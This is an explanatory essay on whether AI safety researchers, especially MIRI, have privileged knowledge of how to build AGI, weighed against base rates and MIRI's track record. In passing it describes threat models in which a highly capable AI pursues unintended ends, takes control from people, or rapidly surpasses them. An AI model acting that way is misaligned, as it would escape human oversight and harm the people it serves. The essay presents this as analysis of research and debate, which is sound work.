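# Do AI Safety Researchers Know Something Special About How to Build AGI? The Claims, the Evidence and the Base Rates

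## What exactly is being claimed?

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence could do harm and how people might prevent it. Much of their work concerns systems already in use, but some concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Some researchers who study AGI have said, or others have taken them to say, that studying its dangers taught them something about what AGI requires, and that publishing it would be too risky. Critics answer that no public evidence supports this, and that people who announce breakthroughs they cannot reveal are nearly always wrong.

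"Knowing something about AGI" can mean knowing how to build it, having done work that made AI systems better, or being good at predicting what those systems will be able to do in five years. People can easily switch between these meanings without noticing.

### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) calls AGI hypothetical and requires a system to equal or surpass human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, quote two other definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Google DeepMind's scale rates a system as "competent AGI" if it matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including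 learning new skills. Anyone who claims to know what AGI requires ought to say which definition they mean, since a method for matching the median skilled adult might not produce a system that beats people at nearly everything.

Capabilities are what AI systems can do and how well they do it. The word also refers to the research that lets them do more.

Alignment is harder to define. Roughly, it means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it as making or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Jha and colleagues find three competing meanings. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the task, and others if it does not create or worsen bad social trends. A third group worries about a highly capable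 system that pursues ends nobody wanted and takes control away from people. The phrase "AI alignment" originated with this third group around 2016, and most people in this dispute use it in that group's sense. The distinction matters much here because, under the task-reliability meaning, progress in alignment is more or less the same as progress in capabilities.

There is no settled definition of "AI safety researcher" either. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They also show that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The claims about AGI come from this narrower group. The broad definition would also include data privacy specialists, and nobody supposes that their work has taught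 them how to build AGI. Below, "safety researcher" means someone whose main work is understanding or reducing the dangers of advanced AI, whether in a company, a university or a nonprofit.

### Where safety work ends and capabilities work begins

Many people work on both AI safety and capabilities. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to oil companies and environmental groups going to the same parties. It notes that two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest capabilities companies at the time.

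The work itself is also hard to sort into alignment and capabilities. A forum post, *Alignment and capabilities*, gives the example of a chess program. Its programmers want it to win, so a version that wins more often is both more capable and closer to what they intended. One reader replied that the line is clear if "alignment" means only methods that keep working once AI has become much more capable than people and their organisations. By that definition, the reader said, capabilities research is going well and alignment research is not. The definition does separate the two, but it is hard to apply today because nobody can yet test a method on the systems it is supposed to work for.

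In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo thinks the terms "alignment" and "capabilities" work well for describing AI systems but badly for describing research. Research is difficult to sort by its effects because breakthroughs tend to affect other fields in ways no one foresees, and because alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Most machine-learning research is also neither alignment nor capabilities research in the relevant sense, since it only improves performance in some narrow area. A commenter proposed sorting by purpose instead, so that work counts as alignment research if the researcher's main goal is to make AI aligned. Ngo objected that, under this definition, you could read every paper by Chris Olah, who is known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, and still not know whether he does alignment research.

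*Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure something separate from general ability. Across dozens of models, scores on many of these benchmarks correlated strongly with general capabilities, so a model could score as "safer" mostly by being better at everything. This makes it harder to measure safety progress separately, though *Safetywashing* cautions that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

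Safety research as a whole can also affect capabilities. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may slow capability development, since nobody can make much use of a system they cannot control. If so, solving those problems would speed it up. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* similarly argues that tools for seeing inside AI models help developers build faster by showing them what they are building.

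All this makes it fairly unsurprising that some safety researchers have improved AI systems. Such an improvement is therefore poor evidence that the researcher behind it knows something unusual about AGI.

### Three claims of different strength

Privileged insight is knowledge about AGI that a group has because of its special work or position, and that equally able outsiders lack. A safety researcher at a leading company may see unreleased models and internal results, and may well know more than a professor elsewhere. But an engineer at the same company who has never thought about safety sees the same things. The advantage comes from working at that company, so it doesn't show that studying the dangers of AI teaches anyone how to build it.

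The strongest claim is to know how to build AGI, meaning to have ideas that, if used, would produce AGI or get most of the way there. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* calls these "ideas knowably sufficient to make an AGI in practice" and doubts that they are widespread or obvious. "Knowably" requires the holder to have good grounds for thinking the ideas will work, rather than a hunch that might turn out to be right. "Sufficient" means that having one of fifty necessary insights is not enough, since someone with that one insight knows something relevant to AGI but can still be nowhere near building it.

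Someone could know how to build AGI without having improved any AI system or being able to predict when a company will build it. For example, a mathematician might have a correct design but have shown it to no one. She may still be bad at predicting the date, since that depends on chips, money and luck.

A weaker claim is that safety researchers have contributed to capabilities, meaning that they have published or deployed work that made AI systems more capable, whatever its purpose. The post *Alignment and capabilities* gives an example. In 2018, Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a safety method, in which AI systems argue over an answer and a person who could not have judged the answer directly judges the argument. According to the post, debate also made image classification more accurate. Researchers can produce such a result without knowing how to build AGI or when it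 will be built.

The weakest claim is that AI safety researchers forecast what AI systems will do, and when, more accurately than other people. Someone may beat most experts at this by plotting past models' test scores against their release dates and extending the line, even if they have never trained a model or had an original idea about intelligence.

The three claims are not completely independent. You would expect the mathematician with the design in her drawer to know at least that AGI is possible. But some are easier to check than others. Anyone can score a forecaster who put dates and probabilities in writing, and a contribution shows up in papers and products. The claim that someone knows how to build AGI would matter most if true, but it is the hardest to check. Such knowledge may leave no evidence until its holder uses it or reveals it, and the people said to have it think that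 doing either would be dangerous.

### The main parties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, is a nonprofit that worked for years on the theory of aligning advanced AI. Its *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* states that policy, communications and technical governance now come before technical alignment research, and that MIRI aims to persuade major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and best-known writer, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, its long-time leader. Jessica Taylor is a former MIRI researcher who has become a critic of the organisation.

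The parties disagree even about who said what. Taylor reported Soares as frequently saying that "we must" create a human emulation, a working copy of a human mind, with nanotechnology that a "genie" AI would design. Soares replied that he would call something like this his "current best concrete idea", and that the difference matters to him. It matters to readers too, because "we must" suggests a settled plan, and people defer more to someone with a plan than to someone with a best guess. Other second-hand reports of what MIRI staff claimed to know deserve the same attention to wording.

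### Why it matters

Claims of this kind have come up in support of short timelines, meaning forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. In a chat transcript from 2022, Taylor, who appears as Jess, says that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AGI to depend mainly on insights, and that they used to think they had some of the relevant ones. Another participant, Ben, complains that Yudkowsky alludes to private information instead of justifying short timelines. Both speakers are critics, and it is disputed whether any such information existed. Not all of MIRI's forecasts rest on secrets. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of a chat from September 2021, opens with Soares putting the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85% and giving reasons that anyone can assess. One reason was that AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go.

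The strong claim also supports secrecy fairly directly. If you had an idea that would take someone most of the way to AGI, and you thought AGI might kill everyone, you would not publish it. MIRI even adopted a policy of keeping research results internal unless it decided to release them. Taylor complains that nobody can then check the work.

Research that nobody can check still needs funding. One commenter on Taylor's transcript said that, as he understood it, Yudkowsky showed insight into the alignment problem in his public writing, and the effective altruism movement, which funds a lot of AI safety work, then gave him something like tenure. On its 2025 fundraising page, MIRI likewise distinguishes donors who are content to back particular people and their experiments from donors who want a specific, known product, and tells the second group to give it less money. Backing people in this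 way is fairly ordinary in research, but it makes funding depend mostly on the donor's judgement of the person.

Another question is whether to defer to safety researchers about AGI. One of the people who ran a series of interviews, mostly with technical researchers, on whether AI would be safe by default admitted to an instinct to defer largely to safety researchers on AGI. Yet many of the reasons the interviewees gave were not especially technical, and the interviewer thought economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge some of them. The commenter who described Yudkowsky's "tenure" wanted to separate funding from deference. He thought it can make sense to pay someone to work on ideas too dangerous to share, without trusting opinions or following instructions that rest on the unshared work. That seems right, but it is hard in practice because people tend to trust those whom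 others fund.

### Base rates, with a medical example

The sceptical case, from a reply in the same discussion, is that lots of people in AI say they have secrets of this kind, so without some evidence an outsider should put the chance that a particular researcher's secrets would produce AGI at about zero. This is an argument from a base rate, which is how often claims of a given kind have turned out to be true. A test for a rare disease, with invented numbers, shows how such arguments work.

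Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it comes back positive for 90% of the people who have it and 5% of the people who don't. If you test positive, many people would guess that you are probably ill.

In a group of 100,000 people, 100 are ill, and 90 of them test positive. The other 99,900 are healthy, but 5% of them, or 4,995 people, also test positive. That makes 5,085 positive results, of which 90 are correct. If you test positive, your chance of being ill is a little under 2%.

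The 1 in 1,000 is the base rate. It also serves here as your prior, the probability you give to something before counting the evidence at hand. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a positive test that is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. The rule for putting the two together is short if you use odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

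The odds of illness before the test were 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 18 gives 18 to 999, which is the same probability of about 2%. The test was good evidence, because it made illness about eighteen times more likely, but illness was very unlikely to begin with.

Evidence can also seem relevant but be nearly worthless. Suppose you feel tired, and so do 60% of people with the disease and 50% of people without it. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so your tiredness raises your chance of having the disease from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.2 in 1,000. Tiredness is weak evidence of the disease because it is almost as common in people who don't have it.

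Most real arguments are about the starting point. A reference class is the set of past cases you compare a new case with to get a base rate, and so far the class has been people in general. Say you come from a family in which 1 person in 20 has the disease. The odds before the test are now 1 to 19, and the same positive result raises them to 18 to 19, a probability of about 49%. Taking the outside view means starting from how similar cases went, and taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of your own case. The two can overlap, because a detail about you, such as your family history, may determine which cases count as similar.

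A second positive test would also help, provided its errors have different causes from the first test's. Its likelihood ratio would again be 18, and the probability for someone with no family history would rise from about 2% to about 24%. But if both tests react to the same harmless substance in your blood, the second adds almost no evidence, however many times the laboratory repeats it.

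## Why might studying the dangers of AI teach someone what AGI requires?

In the medical example, a family history of the disease raised the odds before anyone took a test. A good reason to expect insight from safety researchers would likewise raise the odds that their claims are true, because it would put them in a different reference class from a stranger who says he has solved intelligence. People have offered at least four such reasons.

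### Aiming an optimiser and building one

Alignment researchers want to know how to aim a very powerful optimiser at a goal that people have chosen, and they probably can't learn this without also learning something about what makes an optimiser powerful. An optimiser is a process that searches for whatever does best on some measure. Evolution is one, and its measure is roughly the number of surviving descendants. Another is gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors.

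MIRI took this possibility seriously. In its 2018 research update (Nate 2018), which Soares signed and several colleagues helped write, MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", meaning reaching the point where you can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gives the example of infinity. At ten he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, though he was no cleverer than they had been, because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that he could learn. MIRI hoped to work out such concepts for words like "optimisation" and "aiming".

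Would such concepts also help people who want to build AGI? The update offers two analogies for how things might go.

One is interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so small rounding errors can build up. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower bound and an upper bound. If you ask for the square root of something between 3.9 and 4.1, you get back the bounds 1.97 and 2.03, and the true answer is certain to lie between them. Inventing this took careful thought about errors, and it is a new way of doing arithmetic, but it doesn't make computation faster. If alignment theory turns out like this, it will make AI systems more trustworthy without changing the routes to AGI much.

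The other analogy is probability theory. It cannot identify pictures of cats, and an engineer today can build a program that does so while hardly thinking about probability. Yet researchers relied on probability and statistics when they discovered machine learning, and they still think in those terms. For instance, an image classifier usually gives each label a probability, and training raises the probability of the correct label. If alignment theory turns out to be similar, publishing it could lead to much more capable AI, perhaps years later and through the work of people who don't care about alignment.

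Nate thought it was very difficult to tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. He thought MIRI should spread the first kind of result as widely as possible, but that it was much less clear that publishing the second kind would do good.

In the update, MIRI said it had promising research directions and was worried about side effects, but it did not claim to know how to build AGI. It was looking for new foundations for optimisation, as broadly applicable as gradient descent but easier to understand and aim. That goal was ambitious, and success might well have counted as a contribution to capabilities. But MIRI did not claim to have succeeded, and it was not trying to beat existing machine learning on speed or ease of use. Nate wrote that the algorithms under study would not be sorting cat pictures anytime soon, and guessed that most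 outsiders would see no practical interest in them.

Jessica Taylor objects that the side effects have not turned up. In the 2022 exchange on the forum LessWrong, writing as Jess, she asks readers to imagine that the community's roughly 14 years of effort on aligned AI had gone into building AGI instead. The effort produced mathematical tools such as updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whatever policy it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, and logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Taylor considers these tools pretty far from enhancing AI capabilities. She grants that they would have been more useful for capabilities if that had been the goal, but she thinks the total work would still be small compared with what a general system requires.

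Taylor accepts that alignment and AGI are similar problems, arguing that both call for tools that work in situations nobody planned for. She concludes that both are very hard, though someone more hopeful might conclude that progress on one is also progress on the other.

Nate could answer that he never expected quick results. He wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to. Probability theory is centuries older than the neural networks that rely on it. But an idea that might matter in thirty years gives an outsider little reason to think that its holder could build AGI now, and MIRI itself lost hope in the 2018 programme within about two years.

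### Why MIRI kept its results to itself

In the same update, MIRI announced a secrecy policy called "nondisclosed-by-default". It would usually make an exception only where it expected a release to help safety. MIRI's stated reasons suggest that the policy was not a sign of a dangerous discovery, though it can look like one to an outsider.

Several of MIRI's reasons for keeping its work private had nothing to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. Nate compared its work to the journals of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell later turned those intuitions into a few equations. Most physicists could safely skip the journals and wait for the equations, and Nate thought most AI researchers could likewise wait for MIRI to finish. He also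 noted that many start-up founders find it easier to concentrate when nobody is watching.

Another reason was that researchers were censoring themselves. They knew that an insight about alignment might lead to one about capabilities, so they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not had time to think through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, a researcher could tell colleagues about an idea first and wait to consider whether it was dangerous until someone wanted to publish it. Nate found this helpful even when the fear later looked paranoid or silly.

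MIRI also had a low threshold for worrying about capabilities. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that the group tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, even though it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

An organisation with these habits would probably keep its work private whether or not it had found anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would do so 95% of the time if it had a dangerous insight and 80% if it did not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, the same as for tiredness in the medical example. An outsider can therefore infer very little from MIRI's secrecy about what it knew.

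The policy had drawbacks, which Nate expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge researchers, donors would find it harder to judge MIRI, and scientists elsewhere would give MIRI less feedback. The loss of feedback seems the most serious drawback for anyone wondering whether MIRI had privileged insight, because a group that hears less criticism is more likely to believe in an idea that doesn't work.

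### Thinking about the whole system

For decades most AI researchers worked on narrow tasks such as recognising faces or playing chess. People who worried about AGI had to think about a complete general system, because they expected the danger to come from its generality. They may therefore have started on some questions before other researchers had to face them.

Nate gives the example of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at chess and Go but reason only about a board. That is one reason nobody needs to fear that they will take over the world, even on extremely powerful computers. Some alignment problems seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is surprisingly hard to say what reasoning about the world means. Ancient people did it without knowing that the universe follows physical equations. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full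 of spirits is still thinking about the world, in some sense that a chess program is not. Someone who works on this puzzle to make AI safe is also working on what makes intelligence general.

MIRI's research on "embedded agency" grew out of similar questions and dealt with problems that someone improving image classifiers in 2014 could ignore. An AGI would be part of the world it acts on, unlike a chess program, which is separate from its board. It would be smaller than that world, so it could not hold a complete model of it. It would also have to reason about itself, and some of its parts might work against others.

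But you can know what a finished machine must do without knowing how to make one. Many people in 1850 could have said that a flying machine needs lift, power and steering.

Nate himself raises a deeper objection. As far as he can tell, nobody needs coherent concepts to reach AGI, because hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that help, will do. Evolution produced human beings this way without any model of the process. Gradient descent is similar. Engineers choose the network's general layout, the data and the measure of error, and training then produces inner workings that nobody designed and that people only partly understand. If a company builds AGI this way, the network will have to handle the problems of embedded agency somehow, but the engineers may never solve them on paper.

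Nate sees this as a reason to be afraid. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and they ended up wanting ice cream and inventing birth control. A network trained towards one goal might likewise end up pursuing another. But his point also weakens the case for privileged insight, because if people can build AGI without understanding it, those who understand it best may have no advantage in building it.

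A commenter in the 2022 LessWrong exchange made this more concrete, suggesting to Taylor that human culture may already contain all the patterns and forms of reasoning general intelligence requires, and that machine learning could distil them into a model without any general theory. Taylor, as Jess, replied that culture is more like a protocol that runs on human brains. A machine could learn which message must follow which on the Internet without learning what people use the Internet for. She thought copying culture would yield imitations that produce "semi-grammatical text" but lack certain kinds of understanding, especially any connection to the real world. Language models have since gone far beyond semi-grammatical text, and the commenter's guess has held up much better than hers, though she may still be right that they lack something.

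### Secrets in small groups

Small groups sometimes know something important that everyone else has missed. Nate thinks the history of science shows that conceptual breakthroughs regularly come from small communities. If he is right, being small did not hold the AI safety field back in its early years, and may even have helped.

The Wright brothers are a favourite example, and an unusually good one for this argument because danger helped motivate their work. *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, from The Roots of Progress, recounts that the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal lost control in the air, fell and broke his neck, and that news of his death moved the Wrights to take up the problem of flight. Control was both their main safety problem and a large part of what they had to solve to turn a glider into a useful aeroplane. They also found the published aerodynamic tables unreliable,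 so they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements, which for a while gave them knowledge of flight that almost nobody else had.

So people can learn how to build a dangerous thing by taking its danger seriously. But the Wrights learned by building and testing, because no theory of the time was good enough to guide them. MIRI's researchers had no AGI to test and mostly worked on theory.

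In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, disagreed about whether the Wright brothers had a secret, meaning important knowledge that gives its holder an edge. They also disagreed about whether anyone could have such a secret about AGI.

Christiano conceded that the Wrights knew a few things. But their first aeroplane was worth very little, so few people were competing with them. Aircraft became important only after a lot more work and investment, and by then flight was an industry. He reasoned that technologies usually take a great deal of work to become valuable, and that more people work on a problem as the rewards grow. AI already had many well-funded laboratories, and he expected investment to grow enormously before AGI arrived. In a field like that, he thought, you should rarely find a small, cheap idea worth a fortune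 that everyone else has overlooked.

Yudkowsky thought that this kind of reasoning makes history look tidier than it was. The Wrights' machine flew when earlier machines had not. People can fit the flight into a grand story about transport afterwards, but he doubted such a story would have helped anyone predict it at the time. He agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but thought that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough, and noted that teams of core researchers often don't scale well past about 50.

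According to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who joined the discussion, Yudkowsky compares the first flight to the arrival of AGI, while Christiano compares that flight to something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. If Christiano is right, the time when a small team like the Wright brothers could make a comparable breakthrough in AI ended years ago.

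They argued over evidence from computer Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on Elo, a rating scale for players. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress at the old rate in roughly five years. After allowing for more powerful hardware and other factors, Christiano put it about ten years ahead of the trend. That is a big jump, but he would expect big jumps in a field like computer Go, where hardly anyone had invested before DeepMind arrived with a large team.

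The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, fits Christiano's view less well. He said he would be surprised by a clever new idea that helped more than spending four times as much on computing. On the figures he took from the transformer paper, the gain over earlier translation systems was equivalent to about 10 times the computing for English to French and about 100 times for English to German. He accepted this as evidence against his view, though he expected such gains to shrink as the field grew. Yudkowsky expected more ideas that would bring gains that large.

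The transformer came from a small team at Google, which published it. This supports the idea that a few people can find something very valuable in a busy field, but it does not show that a nonprofit could keep such an idea private for years while the rest of the field fails to find it.

Others have challenged Christiano's notion of a crowded field. One reader pointed out that few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wrights began, but that flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. If you can choose a field's boundaries afterwards, you can always draw them so that the winner had few competitors. Christiano's rule alone doesn't settle whether alignment theory in 2010 was a neglected area of AI or part of a crowded field that had looked at such theory and moved on.

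Ben, the participant in the 2022 chat who complained about private information, offered an anecdote about a neglected idea. The founder of a speech-recognition company had told him that the company beat its rivals on accuracy by hiring linguists, who were cheaper than machine-learning programmers. Later companies spent their money on programmers and computing instead. The story is second-hand and nobody can check it, but it describes a busy field that left a useful idea unused.

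Yudkowsky also argued from how rare exceptional people are. He said Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to take over Apple, even with practically unlimited money to offer. Yudkowsky had also hoped that his own writing would turn up people who could replace him, and he considered that effort largely a failure. If exceptional people have so few near-equals, perhaps exceptional ideas do too, and a secret could survive because hardly anyone is able to find it. When Richard Ngo asked for a source on Jobs, Yudkowsky said he was relying on memory of what an acquaintance had told him. Christiano saw no conflict in expecting people to differ greatly and technologies to improve gradually. His reply seems right, since the record of past technologies is a better guide to AI than one company's search for a chief executive.

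Even a real secret may not last, because someone else may discover it independently. Nate listed this possibility among the drawbacks of delaying publication. In the chat that Jess posted, an anonymous critic claims that Yudkowsky came to expect AGI sooner after someone else thought of an idea he had believed was his alone. Taylor, another critic, agreed that this was one of several causes.

Christiano's objection has also grown stronger. In 2005 very few people were trying to build AGI, and someone who thought hard about it might easily have been first to an idea. By 2026 some of the world's richest companies were competing to build it.

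### A missing paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical brain-like AGI, argued in 2025 that AGI may not come from the crowded part of the field, as all of this assumes. People call his scenario "foom and doom", where "foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI's abilities. He expects an AI far more capable than people to emerge over days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power, in an unprepared world much like today's.

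His argument depends on the claim that intelligence has a fairly simple core, much more powerful than current methods, which nobody has yet discovered. As evidence that such a core can exist, he cites the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. People do particle physics and build spacecraft although neither activity existed while their brains were evolving, so something in those brains must be very general. In one of his examples, a machine running a similar algorithm might start out knowing nothing about cryptocurrency and, after 24 hours of reading and trying out the code, understand it better than any human expert.

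How simple the algorithm could be depends partly on how brains work. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views. In the first, the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms that evolved for separate jobs, and learning plays a minor role. In the second, the brain relies on one general learning algorithm, an idea that goes back to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple and uniform architecture. If the first view is right, there may be no single core algorithm to find, and an insight into one mechanism wouldn't explain the rest.

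A single insight is much more valuable if Byrnes is right that AGI requires only one missing algorithm and a room full of ordinary computers, because whoever has the algorithm is nearly finished. If AGI requires many insights, someone who has one of them is still far from building it. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2021, when he said that with a textbook from the future you could start with an empty file and need only about five person-years of work. A missing paradigm would also partly answer Christiano, because a field can have a great many people working on language models and very few working on other approaches.

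One reader doubted that so little computing would be enough. Learning involves trying things and evaluating the results, which can use a lot of resources from the start and may be hard to do unnoticed. Byrnes had also imagined an AI that does the work of all the world's scientists, with hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments running at once. The same reader thought people would surely see that coming.

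Byrnes's argument also doesn't support claims of secret knowledge, because nobody has discovered the algorithm he describes. Even if the algorithm exists, that gives no reason to think that safety researchers have it or are more likely than neuroscientists to find it. Byrnes doesn't recommend looking for it either. He regards inventing the next paradigm as part of the problem, and complains that the researchers now attempting it talk as though they were doing safety work.

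Progress since 2021 has also made the view somewhat less likely. Yudkowsky said then that he did not expect AGI to come from making the same kind of network bigger, which he jokingly called "Stack More Layers". He thought it would take at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. Christiano thought that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, was not yet useful but would improve fairly smoothly with scale and further research. Coding assistants have since become everyday tools, and language models kept improving quickly through 2026. If current methods lacked an essential ingredient, you would expect them to stall somewhere, but there has been no general stall so far.

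This is only moderate evidence. Companies added new training methods along with more computing power, so the record does not show that scale alone is enough. Byrnes can also accept that language models will become extremely useful and still argue that they will never match what a brain can do. A very different and cheaper route to AGI could exist even if the expensive one works.

But scaling reduces the value of a private insight even if it leaves Byrnes's algorithm undiscovered. Nate made this point about MIRI's own work in 2018. He wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's ideas were unlikely to have much influence on capabilities, because other people would build AGI without them.

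## What became of the claims to secret knowledge?

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so they had little reason to hide good ideas. As a result, many of the Institute's first claims are public, and anyone can check how they turned out.

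### A programming language for AI

In July 2001 the Singularity Institute launched a project to create Flare, a programming language. KurzweilAI (2001), in *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched*, quoted Yudkowsky as saying that existing AI tools were inadequate and that Flare would let an AI tinker with its own source code. In the Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001), the developers wrote that "Flare is really good" and that it contained concepts nobody had seen before. They expected to use it to solve problems that no other language could realistically handle.

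Most programmers write code as plain text. Flare's main idea was to keep both the program and its data in XML, a format that puts each piece of information between labelled tags. You can add a labelled piece to an XML file without disturbing the others, so a programmer could attach notes to any part of a Flare program, and other programs could read them.

An AI working on its own code could then look up a note on what a function does, rewrite the function, and run a test stored in another note to see whether the new version was better. But the AI would still have to think of a better version, which is the hard part. The developers knew this, and estimated that 90% of self-improving AI, and maybe 97%, was cognitive science and had very little to do with programming languages.

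Flare was a tool for people who hoped to build AGI, and the Institute did not present it as the secret of how to do it. The developers chose an open-source licence, so it was not private either. In an overview of the project, the Singularity Institute (2001) called Flare a proposal and hoped to write the first line of code in late August. It expected to start on the AI before Flare was ready, and thought its programmers would then have to imitate Flare in Python.

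By 2003 Yudkowsky expected to work in Java instead. The Institute is not known to have released a working version of Flare. Programmers who read the plans years later liked some of the features, though one thought the plans were far too ambitious for a small team. Another had a low opinion of them but admitted that it came mostly from hindsight.

The developers wrote that a new language has to be really good to survive, so Flare's failure is weak evidence about whether they understood intelligence. It is better evidence about how they judged their own ideas, because they were sure Flare was good in the same year that they still hoped to start writing it.

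### The 2001 forecast and the unpublished theory

The Institute's early confidence went well beyond Flare. According to Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Yudkowsky apparently believed in 2001 that his small team could develop a "final stage AI" that would "reach transhumanity" (roughly, become smarter than people) between 2005 and 2020, most likely in 2008 or 2010. Unlike most AI forecasts, this one was about the forecaster's own project, so it shows how much he thought his team knew or could soon work out.

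Yudkowsky seems to have been counting on a software breakthrough more than on better hardware. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, one participant wondered which of the two his date depended on, and guessed software because of his writings on "seed AI". A seed AI would start with modest abilities and become more intelligent by improving its own program.

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page, lists several documents Yudkowsky wrote between 1998 and 2002 on designing superhuman AI. In *The Plan to Singularity* he presented Flare alongside "Aicore", an AI architecture, and warned that the purpose of Flare might not become clear until a later part about a compiler that optimises itself. Another document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, was described as "the first serious attempt" to design an AI that could become smarter than people, and was meant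 to cover every component of a complete mind.

The closest thing to a claim of secret knowledge from this period is on a recruitment page, *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*. Yudkowsky had already put a paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, online. He wrote on the recruitment page that the Institute planned to use the successor to that paper's theory, which was "considerably deeper". He said the newer theory would save time and the project might need fewer people, though they would have to be brilliant.

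This comes close to the strong claim of knowing how to build AGI, since very few people had seen the theory and Yudkowsky apparently thought a tiny team could build a mind with it. But Yudkowsky doesn't call the theory dangerous in the passage Garfinkel quotes, and few people may have seen it only because he hadn't written it up.

*Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), a blog post, dates the recruitment page to 2003, when Yudkowsky was 24. A machine-learning researcher had told the blogger that the page was clearly the work of a crank, and the blogger at first took it for a parody. Yudkowsky had written, for instance, that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". When the blogger asked him about the page in 2017, Yudkowsky skimmed it and did not retract it. He said he saw it more as a scientist sees an old paper after the science has moved on.

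None of this work had produced a transhuman AI by 2020. Garfinkel's impression is that the technical work has not held up well. He knows of no promising later research that builds on *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which Yudkowsky seems to have written without machine learning in mind. But Garfinkel admits that he had not read that document or properly read *Levels*. He chose his examples to show overconfidence, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in his post. His judgement of the published theories is therefore fairly tentative, and he could not judge the successor.

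The Institute also turned to alignment around 2003, before most of the forecast period had passed, because Yudkowsky had decided that he was completely wrong to expect intelligence to bring morality. He has since disavowed all his work from before 2003. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky mainly criticizes his old plans for AGI for ignoring how difficult and important alignment is. As far as Garfinkel knows, Yudkowsky has never publicly discussed his overconfidence in the plans themselves.

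It is therefore partly fair to say that the forecast failed because the team stopped trying, but Yudkowsky was still recruiting programmers for the AI project in 2003. If his theory had been nearly sufficient, you might also expect other people to have rediscovered important parts of it by now. Engineers instead built today's systems by training enormous networks, which is very different from designing a mind component by component. The theory was probably nowhere near enough to build AGI, though nobody can be certain without reading it.

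### The research MIRI kept private

From 2018 outsiders had much less evidence to judge by. MIRI had started a new research programme in 2017 and kept most of it private, as much for speed and concentration as for safety. At the end of 2019 it described its progress as steady but was disappointed with the concrete results.

A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the private work he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* put it more mildly, as "less concrete progress than we expected".

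Soares wasn't sure why the search for an alternative to gradient descent had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the underlying theory might have been wrong.

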